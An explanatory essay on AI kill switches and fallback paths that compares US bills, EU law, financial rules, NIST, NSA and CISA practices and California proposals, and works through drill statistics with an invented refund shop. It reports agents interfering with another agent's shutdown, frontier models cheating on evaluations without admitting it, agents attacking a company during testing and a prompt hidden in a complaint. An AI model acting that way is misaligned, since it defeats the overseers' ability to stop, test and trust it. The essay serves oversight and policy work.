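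The shop itself would be exempt because the bill covers only companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also be worth more than $100 million. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

Fallback paths appear only in a list of measures that the Secretary must "consider" when writing the detailed rules. One measure is moving an operation that depends on the AI system to "a backup system or an earlier version". Nobody would have to build such a backup unless the rules required it.

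The bill requires the Secretary to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days and to issue rules on the shutdown capability every year. The standards or rules could include drills, but the bill doesn't require drills or set a test schedule.

### An audit after the emergency

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary can order a company to act after determining that a serious incident has occurred. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify the stop through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The first outside check of a kill switch would therefore come after it was needed in a real incident, too late to prevent the damage from a hidden failure.

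Reportable incidents under the bill include loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception helps honest testers, since a company wouldn't have to report an agent that resisted a stop order in a drill. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a company in the same position could argue that the bill didn't apply. The argument would be weak, because the harm reached an outside company, but clearer wording would rule it out.

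Penalties can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. However, a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

Because the 30 days start at discovery, the clause gives companies little reason to test often. Suppose two companies each have a switch that develops a hidden failure every two years on average. If one company tests monthly and the other yearly, their switches will be broken about 2% and 21% of the time, respectively. Neither company violates the law if it repairs every fault within 30 days of finding it.

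Read literally, the clause also covers emergency orders. A company that took 29 days to obey an order because of a technical defect could claim that it owed nothing rather than up to $580 million. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the dispute by excluding emergency orders from the clause. Congress could also start the 30-day period at the last passed test, so that only companies that tested about once a month could rely on the clause.

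### Senator Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. By his description, reported by Anews, any advanced AI model sold in the United States would need a kill switch, and its developer would decide when to use the switch. A company could therefore comply without showing the switch to anyone, unless the bill includes a check that Kennedy's summary leaves out.

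On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent on his AI kill-switch bill, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The bill was not voted down, but its prospects look poor. Kennedy told Fox News that his party's senators had "no appetite" to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considers his bill imperfect but necessary.

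### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk AI systems, but the relevant duties don't apply yet. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", which is more demanding than just stopping. For an agent that handles money, a safe state would presumably exclude half-finished payments.

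Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback path is one permitted way to meet the requirement rather than a separate duty.

The refund agent would normally fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list also includes systems that classify emergency calls, so the hospital's system in the earlier example would be high-risk.

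Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, using measures and thresholds set in advance. The tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one for a stop function. A substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment. This resembles the change-triggered tests that suit software, but the Act sets no fixed interval for repeating a stop test. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and authorities see the documents if they ask.

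Organisations that use a high-risk system, such as the hospital, must also suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. The Act doesn't require the hospital to train enough people to sort the calls by hand, though health regulators might.

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028.

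### Financial rules that require a test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 11 requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans "at least yearly" and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at very small firms, the tests must include switching from the main infrastructure to the backup.

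DORA covers a firm's information technology whatever the software does, so it applies to AI even though it has no special regime for it. If a bank uses a hosted model to screen payments, its continuity tests must cover the loss of that model. Article 28 also requires the bank to have an exit plan for any outside provider that supports a critical or important function, to test the plan sufficiently and to review it periodically. Customers would need such a plan if a provider suddenly withdrew a model.

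A yearly test would be too infrequent for an agent that changes every month, so the rule about substantive changes matters more. A new model provider would surely count, but an edited prompt is harder to classify, even though it can make a fallback model approve claims it should reject. A cautious bank would retest after both. DORA also focuses on keeping services running and recovering them, so a good result in a continuity test is weak evidence that the bank can stop a misbehaving agent. British financial regulators require firms to set limits on tolerable disruption, called impact tolerances, and test whether they can stay within them.

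EU trading law directly requires a kill switch. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, governs investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders", which it calls *kill functionality*. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that staff can tell what to stop.

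The regulation requires a yearly self-assessment that includes a stress test of the firm's systems and controls, including the kill functionality. The firm has to run the systems at twice the highest message volume of the past six months, and separately at twice the highest trading volume. If the refund shop had to meet a similar standard, it would test its stop at 600 requests a minute, double its peak of 300. That could reveal a stop flag that works under light load but can't be read when the agent overloads the database.

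Knight Capital's router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A drill with ten orders would have revealed little about stopping it. Even a perfect kill function under Article 12 would not have reversed those trades, because it cancels only unexecuted orders. The regulation addresses this by requiring firms to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to test their continuity arrangements every year.

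The trading rule applies to AI whenever an algorithm sets details such as an order's price or timing with little or no human involvement. The rule would cover an AI agent that trades shares for an investment firm, but not one that only drafts research for human traders. It also doesn't cover an agent that orders groceries for a supermarket, because it applies only to financial instruments.

The firm assesses itself, which is a weakness. Its internal audit team, if it has one, must audit the validation report, senior management must approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. Supervisors can ask for details of the testing. These checks make it harder to ignore a bad result, but they don't stop a firm from choosing an easy drill within the required volumes.

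### Voluntary standards for AI agents

American standards for AI are mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Manage 2.4 of the framework recommends mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It also recommends that people understand their responsibilities for using these mechanisms. That would help a duty manager who doesn't know whether she may stop an AI refund agent, but Manage 2.4 doesn't specify a test or how often to run one.

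The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has adapted the framework into a profile for AI agents. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, the profile recommends automatic shutdowns when measurements cross a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop agents from evading either. *Kill Switches* criticizes the profile for treating shutdown as stopping a single entity, since an agent may already have handed tasks and access keys to other agents.

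That gap is real, and the refund shop would face it if it stopped only its coordinating agent. The critique's remedy is to add controls, from its author's own catalogue of 48, that quarantine agents and limit how much they can do. Each added control can also fail unnoticed, so the controls help only if someone tests them and they don't all depend on the same component.

NIST added ten design tenets for agents' digital identities on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and recording its actions in a trail the agent can't alter. A duty manager can cut off revocable access, and an observer can use the protected record to check the result. But the tenets describe how to build a system, not how often to test it, and NIST acknowledges that current standards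 and technology don't fully meet all of them.

NIST may emphasize testing more in its planned guidance for critical infrastructure. In a concept note for that guidance, NIST gives the example of agents that respond to cyberattacks and have "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified guardrails". The guidance would be another voluntary document, and the note doesn't yet explain what testing these guardrails would involve.

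### Checks before a restart

The most detailed American guidance on stopping agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published with NIST and CISA on 16 October 2026. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order in September required federal agencies to use that term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

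The agencies recommend that operators test their controls before deployment by having both human testers and AI systems try to defeat them, using AI only where it can't harm critical systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the practices include drills, independent auditors and mechanisms to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. Operators should assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

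Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These checks are sensible because an incident often shows that at least one control has failed, and others may share the fault.

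But checks tied to deployment and restarts don't happen on a regular schedule. A refund agent that never has an incident could run for a year while its stop flag becomes unreliable, unless the shop also holds scheduled drills. The agencies recommend shutdown policies for when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, so an operator wouldn't have to wait for visible harm before stopping an agent.

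The definition of an incident is also too narrow for the shop, because it covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. If a customer hides a command in a complaint and the agent pays a forbidden refund, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the refund would not count as an incident. The duty manager needs the same kill switch in both cases, so the shop's drills should include both instructed and uninstructed failures.

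### California's demand for proof

California may go further than federal guidance by requiring developers to show that they can shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order didn't require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It returned to an idea from S.B. 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

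Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order also sought advice on independent verification of developers' safety frameworks. S.B. 53, a 2025 California law, already requires large developers to publish those frameworks.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November. Newsom presented it two days later. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that developers of large AI systems "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies". Newsom's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, instead calls for "verified risk-containment protocols".

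A law could require a developer to have a shutdown protocol or to demonstrate that it can shut a system down. An auditor can verify a protocol by reading it and checking that it names the right people and controls, but a demonstration requires the developer to stop a system while the auditor watches. Lawmakers who want evidence that a switch works should require the demonstration.

The report proposes giving this work to licensed independent verification organisations. They would turn state standards into test procedures, carry out ongoing assessments and have sufficient access to the models. They would also send regulators unredacted findings, so a developer couldn't remove a failed drill. Neither CalMatters nor UA.News gives a maximum time to stop or an interval between demonstrations, although these limits would strongly affect how much the tests reveal.

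A useful standard would also specify where the stop has to take effect. Anthropic could presumably show an auditor within minutes that its own servers refuse requests for one model. But the Fable 5 withdrawal suggests that the cloud companies reselling a model take longer to stop serving it, and a demonstration on Anthropic's servers alone would not test that.

Auditors may also be too lenient with the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters. The CalMatters report suggests that the state could assign auditors itself and should be able to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. This would make it harder for a developer to choose the auditor with the least demanding drill.

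### When the state gives the stop order

California's proposed shutdown power would apply earlier than the one in H.R. 9917. State officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, without waiting for an incident. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters describes the power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system.

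Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. They can choose a narrow measure only if the developer can stop part of its service, which Anthropic couldn't do for foreign nationals using Fable 5. An auditor should therefore ask to see some smaller shutdowns as well as the largest one.

California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so other operators could check sooner whether their own switches have the same fault.

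None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. California has already passed two laws on the people who would do the checking: S.B. 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and A.B. 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

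In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), which notes that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and tests models through voluntary cooperation. The committee lists the lack of powers to halt deployment and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps. Its recommendations don't bind the government, and the NCSC's advice to be able to "pull the plug" is also non-binding.

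The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Status in November 2026 | What must exist | When to test it | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Four ways to stop or restrict a model | No schedule | Federal officials, after an emergency order |
| EU AI Act | Law, with these duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | A stop function for high-risk systems | Before sale or use, and after substantial changes | Usually authorities on request |
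| DORA | In application | Continuity, recovery and exit plans | Continuity and recovery yearly, and after substantive changes to critical systems | Financial supervisors |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | In application | A way to cancel trading orders immediately | Yearly, including at twice peak volume | Internal audit, and supervisors on request |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Ways to block, contain or terminate agents | Before deployment and before a restart | Independent auditors, as a recommendation |
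| California's report | Proposal | A demonstrated ability to shut down | Ongoing assessments | Licensed verifiers, who report to the state |

### The case against a broad mandate

When Senator Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines, medical tools and much of the economy before Congress understood the technology. The next day he told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

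When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he criticised rules that apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of AI systems regardless of how people use them, according to a passage quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation. The objection is reasonable in practice, because a word game that uses a model to write hints doesn't need quarterly shutdown drills, and a hospital may endanger patients if it stops its call system before enough staff are available.

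Supporters of H.R. 9917 can answer that it covers only very large developers. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that these companies can shut down a system that causes serious harm. Because the bill sets thresholds, Paul's objection is weaker against it than against Kennedy's short description, which leaves "advanced" undefined. But the bill values computing power at current market prices, so a model could fall below the thresholds as computing gets cheaper without becoming any less dangerous.

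Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks before Congress set any requirements. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. A narrow requirement, such as having a large developer stop a test model in front of an auditor, wouldn't have to wait for such a study because it doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligent AI might become.

Opponents may also worry that governments will misuse a power to shut down AI. The Fable 5 order shows that officials can force a withdrawal without a kill-switch law. H.R. 9917 would at least require a report to Congress on each order and let the company seek reconsideration and go to court. But a request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Kennedy's version avoids government orders by leaving the switch with the developer, but the developer may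 be reluctant to turn off a profitable model.

A law could also lock in today's technology. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their practices, which is a good reason not to write a particular stop flag or network design into a statute. The EU's trading rule avoids most of this problem because it requires a result, the immediate cancellation of orders, and a yearly test under heavy load, but lets firms choose their own software.

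Another approach is to hold companies responsible for the damage their AI systems cause and let them decide how to prevent it. In the week California's report came out, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks its agents carried out. The threat of damages gives a developer some reason to test its kill switch, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and outsiders may never see the tests the developer runs.

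H.R. 9917's mandate is narrow and wouldn't make Paul's doctors build a kill switch, but if their prescription software relied on a covered model, a government order could turn that model off while they were seeing patients. The bill requires the developer to notify users only where practicable, and it doesn't require the software's supplier to have a tested fallback. A clinic that wanted one would have to require it in its contract with the supplier and ask to see the result of the last test.

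## What separates readiness from mere existence?

A clinic that asks its software supplier for the latest test result needs to know what a good result looks like. The supplier may truthfully answer that the software has a stop button and a backup model, but both may be useless in an emergency.

A control may not do what its name implies. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval gates, cancel commands and timeouts in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. The frameworks' documentation implies that a paused or cancelled run takes no further action, but Khan found that this held in none of the six. A common fault was that an approval gate paused one branch of a task while a parallel branch continued. In the refund shop, the agent could send a customer a voucher while a manager was still deciding whether to approve a refund, so rejecting the refund would not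 stop the voucher. The tests ran without a language model, so the failures came from the frameworks' code rather than a model's behaviour.

### Six parts of readiness

A standby path is ready if it works from end to end, within a stated time, at full load, with the people on duty and on the current version of the system, and if recent evidence shows all this. Any one part can fail while the other five are in order:

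| Part | Evidence the shop should have | How the refund agent could fail on this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | A bank statement showing when the last refund went out | The agent halts, but the payment provider still pays the queued refunds |
| Stated time | The longest measured stop, and a limit set beforehand | Everything stops, but after 25 minutes instead of five |
| Full load | A test at peak traffic | Model B answers well until calls exceed its limit |
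| People on duty | The names of those who have carried out the procedure | The only manager who knows the procedure is on holiday |
| Current version | The model, prompt and tools used in the last test | An engineer has added a tool since then |
| Recent evidence | The date of the last pass | Model B's key has expired since a test in the spring |

Suppose the shop runs a stop drill on 3 June. An ordinary duty manager stops all 30 workers at peak traffic in under three minutes, and the bank statement confirms it. On 9 June, an engineer gives the agent a tool for ordering gift cards from another company, which sends them out every half hour. On 12 June, the agent starts giving cards to customers who aren't entitled to them. The manager follows the drill procedure correctly, but the cards already ordered still go out because nobody has told her to cancel them. The drill was only nine days old,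 but it took place before the agent could order gift cards.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Staffing is the part of a fallback that companies can most easily lose without noticing. Writing about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. He calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate.

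Shelby sorts AI components by what a firm could do if it lost them. A component is *substitutable* if the firm can switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the service can continue in a reduced or manual form, and *irreducible* if the service fails along with it. A component's class can change even if the AI stays the same. In one of his examples, an AI assistant that answers customers' questions is degradable because a staffed contact centre backs it up. But the firm will be tempted to save money on the contact centre, and every cut brings the assistant closer to being irreducible.

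The refund shop can check this with simple arithmetic. At its peak it receives 18,000 requests an hour. If one employee can handle 12 an hour, replacing the agent would take 1,500 people, far more than the shop could staff. It therefore has to decide how much of the load the manual path must carry. Perez proposes a similar rule for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to maintain a defined minimum service during an interruption, such as enough staff to triage patients, rather than their normal service.

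Suppose the shop decides that the most urgent 2% of requests must get an answer within an hour. That is 360 requests an hour at peak, which takes 30 people. A year later, the manual still lists staff as the fallback if the models fail, but cost cuts have reduced the 30 people to 18. They can handle 216 requests an hour, so 144 urgent customers an hour get no answer in time.

Shelby offers no data on how many firms have fictional fallbacks, and his worked examples are invented. He may also go slightly too far in denying that an unstaffed fallback is a control, since a good written procedure would help a firm that had to hire temporary staff for a long suspension. But the procedure wouldn't help in the first hour, so a firm should describe it as a plan and not list it among its working protections.

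### How long a service may be down, or wrong

The time limit in the definition of readiness can be based on the harm a disruption would cause, as British financial firms do with the impact tolerances mentioned earlier. According to Shelby, a firm sets a tolerance for each important service, as the maximum tolerable duration or extent of disruption, and must be able to stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This approach is useful outside finance because it prevents engineers from measuring how long their fallback takes and then declaring that time acceptable. If the shop's customers can wait four hours for an urgent refund, a fallback that takes six hours to start is not ready, even if it runs smoothly.

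A tolerance expressed only in hours of outage misses silent degradation, because the model stays available while its answers get worse. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model that gets steadily worse at judging a new group of customers but still scores every application on time, so the firm never records a breach.

The refund agent could do the same. If 5% of its 20 refunds a minute broke the shop's policy, it would pay out one forbidden $40 refund a minute, or $2,400 an hour, while maintaining 100% uptime. Over a weekend, the shop would lose about $115,000.

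Shelby's remedy is to set a limit on wrong answers as well as on downtime, and to decide in advance when a declining model counts as failed. The shop could cap forbidden refunds from any one fault at $5,000. At $40 a minute, it would have 125 minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent. A detector like the one discussed earlier, which needs 8,000 answers to detect a 5% error rate, would take about 27 minutes at peak traffic, leaving people more than an hour and a half to stop the agent.

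This doesn't necessarily require new regulation. Shelby's definition of an impact tolerance covers the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a firm could already include wrong answers in its tolerance. The harder problem, as he acknowledges, is measuring them when the model belongs to an outside provider that may change it without notice.

### Permission to stop

A stop mechanism also needs someone who is willing and allowed to use it. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. He died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes while he was caught. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them without permission, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived.

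Perez concludes that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device. He asks four questions about any stop mechanism: what it can interrupt, who may use it and against whose objection, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers belong under "people on duty" in the refund shop's definition of readiness, because a manager who knows every control but needs a director's approval at 3 a.m. can't stop the agent in three minutes.

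Old railway rules show how to make the decision easier. When a train stopped on the line, its guard walked back and placed small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who set one off had no choice but to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The shop could write a similar rule requiring the duty manager to stop the agent if it pays ten forbidden refunds within an hour, even if she can't reach anyone who can explain them.

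The manager also needs protection from blame for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or she will wait until she is certain. But giving too many people the power to stop the system can lead to misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in one year, according to Perez. The shop should therefore give the power to its duty managers and not to every employee with a login.

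A paragraph in the manual is weak evidence that a manager has the authority to stop the agent. A drill gives better evidence if the head of sales phones halfway through and demands that the agent keep running. If the manager stops it anyway and nobody criticizes her afterwards, the other managers will know that they can use this authority in practice.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also tries to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. The other 1,213 divide as follows:

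| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but the technology was missing | 126 |

No stop occurred in 972 incidents, or 80%. Financial Express reported that 80% of incidents had "no usable stop", but the figure in Perez's October version includes 340 incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it. Those 340 bear most directly on readiness, and they make up almost 60% of the roughly 580 incidents in which a stop was available.

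That share is uncertain, however. On 273 of the 972 incidents, the two models disagreed about whether a stop was available or merely possible, as when an operator could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so the true number of neglected stops could be well below 340.

The 80% figure is more reliable, but it doesn't mean that 80% of AI systems lack a working stop. The database collects things that went wrong, so it rarely includes cases where an operator stopped an agent in time. Some harms, such as a fatal car crash in 2016, were over before anyone could have acted. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop.

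Perez took unusual care with the classification. He wrote the instructions before the models classified any of the 1,400 incidents, registered his method for settling disagreements before applying it, and resolved the remaining doubtful cases against his own argument. But two models can make the same mistake, and when he rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly from the difficult ones, he changed five.

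The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends heavily on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez counted these harms as legal gaps, and they make up much of the database. The pattern reverses for agents, with the technology missing in 30 of the 35 incidents in which an autonomous system could in principle have been stopped but no stop existed. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the refund agent.

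### How much a run of passes proves

A company with drill records can at least count its passes. For a short run, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a better limit than the rule itself. Suppose the shop's kill switch has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure chance that *n* passes can't rule out at 95% confidence, the shop sets this equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

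p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a kill switch passes twelve straight drills, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A switch that fails that often would pass all twelve drills about 5% of the time.

| Passes in a row | Failure chance could still be as high as | Time needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 29 | 10% | About 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | About 5 years |
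| 299 | 1% | About 25 years |

The 22% is an upper limit on the switch's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The switch may be nearly perfect, and engineers who know its design may have good reason to think so, but the twelve passes alone don't show it. If one drill fails, the number of drills needed to establish a 1% limit rises from 299 to 473.

The shop can't wait 25 years, but it can automate the technical part of the drill. A program that stops and restarts a test agent every five minutes would complete 299 runs in about 25 hours. Drills that include a manager will still be rare. With 299 automated passes and 12 passes with a manager, the chance that a real stop fails could still be about 23%. Almost all of that risk comes from the human part, so the shop would learn more from a few extra drills with people than from another thousand automated runs.

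The formula also assumes that drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Scripted drills break this assumption. If the same manager stops the same test agent at 10 a.m. on the first Tuesday of every month, the twelfth drill mostly repeats the first. Suppose the switch fails whenever the agent overloads the database, which happens in 30% of real emergencies. The shop could pass 299 drills on quiet mornings and still fail in three emergencies out of ten. If it instead picked each drill's conditions at random from a realistic list of emergencies, it would have about a 1.4% chance (0.7¹²) of missing the fault in twelve drills.

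The number of agents is one condition to vary in shutdown tests. In an experiment by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, reported by Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

The shop also learns more from recording how long each drill took than from recording only whether it passed. Suppose the limit is 180 seconds and the last five drills took 120, 131, 144, 158 and 170 seconds. All five passed, but the times are rising and the next drill may well exceed the limit.

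### Two firms compared

Alder and Birch are invented online shops with similar refund agents. Alder has a well-written manual for its kill switch, and Birch has a year of drill records:

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything stop? | The manual describes a stop flag and a way to revoke credentials | Bank statements from 12 drills show the last refund each time; two drills failed, and the repairs passed a retest |
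| How quickly? | "Immediately" | 171 seconds at worst since the repairs, with a limit of 180 |
| At what load? | The manual doesn't mention load | All 30 workers at normal traffic, never at peak |
| Who can do it? | "The duty manager" | Four of the six duty managers have done it |
| May she act alone? | Two directors must approve | Yes, and one manager did so while the head of sales objected |
| On which version? | The one launched in January | The current one, except for a prompt that someone edited yesterday |
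| How recent is the evidence? | A vendor's certificate from 14 months ago | Nine days |

A buyer who skims both files might prefer Alder, because its file contains no failures. Birch's file contains two, and it also shows that Birch has never tested a stop at peak traffic, that two managers have no practice, and that the slowest stop came within nine seconds of the limit. Birch isn't fully ready by the six-part definition.

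But Birch knows what to do next. It can schedule a drill at peak traffic and put the two remaining managers in charge of later ones. Alder may have the better switch, since good engineers can build something that works without ever testing it. Nobody can tell from the manual whether they did, and the rule about two directors suggests that a stop at night would be slow. In one afternoon, Alder's first drill could reveal any fault that has appeared since January, so Alder would probably learn much more from it than Birch would from its thirteenth.

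Formal requirements can push a company towards Alder's kind of file. Perez notes that Microsoft, in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, asks developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every user. A developer could answer from a design document, so the requirement would be far more useful if it called for the time measured in the last rehearsal.

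### Who should judge

The company is the obvious first judge of readiness. Its engineers know where the queues and credentials are, and they can test every week at little cost. But they also have reasons to want the tests to pass. Perez sees this as a general problem with AI oversight, because the developer usually knows the most about a system and would lose the most if someone stopped it.

It is much easier to verify that a system has stopped than that a model has been deleted. Regulators sometimes have to take a company's word for a deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that an outsider can't easily verify such a deletion, because someone can quickly copy a model. An auditor can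 verify a stop by watching the payments cease, without seeing the model's weights or understanding how it works, so the usual objection that outsiders can't inspect a model mostly doesn't apply here.

Customers can also judge readiness. Homeland Security Newswire advises organisations not to give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop when ordered to. Buyers have the most influence before they sign the contract, so that is a good time to demand a drill. The drill covers only the version on sale at the time, so buyers should also secure the right to see later results.

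Schemes for professional outside checks are beginning to appear. California plans ongoing verification, and Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. Perez notes that participation is voluntary for developers and that the verifiers can't compel access from those who decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and the proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes the right to publish. These promises would rest on contracts, and Perez wants enforceable rights of access instead.

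Compulsory access would help most with large developers, whose failures can harm people who never agreed to a contract. It would be excessive for the refund shop, which could instead ask its accountant or an engineer from another company to observe two drills a year. The observer should choose the date and the scenario, and read the bank statement itself rather than a summary. Outsiders will always see fewer drills than the staff do, so they are most useful for checking whether the staff keep honest records.

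### When the score becomes the goal

Managers and buyers will want to reduce all this to a number. That number should be the lowest of the six parts' scores, not their average. If the shop averages the six with equal weight, a kill switch that stops everything except the refunds scores five out of six, or 83%, even though it doesn't do its job.

Once bonuses or contracts depend on a score, staff are also more tempted to run easy tests. If the score rewards the number of drills, for example, they will run many short ones. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. In an extreme case that Perez cites, Volkswagen's managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

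The shop can make its score harder to game by varying the drills and publishing the conditions next to the result. A reader learns little from "stopped in 171 seconds" without knowing how many workers were running, who gave the order and what the drill left out. Results from real emergencies should count for more than results from drills, because nobody chose the conditions of the emergency.

Unlike a car in an emissions test, an AI agent may try to game a test without anyone programming it to. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. The agent that the shop is trying to stop should therefore have no access to the drill's schedule, its pass marks or the log the observer uses to calculate the score.
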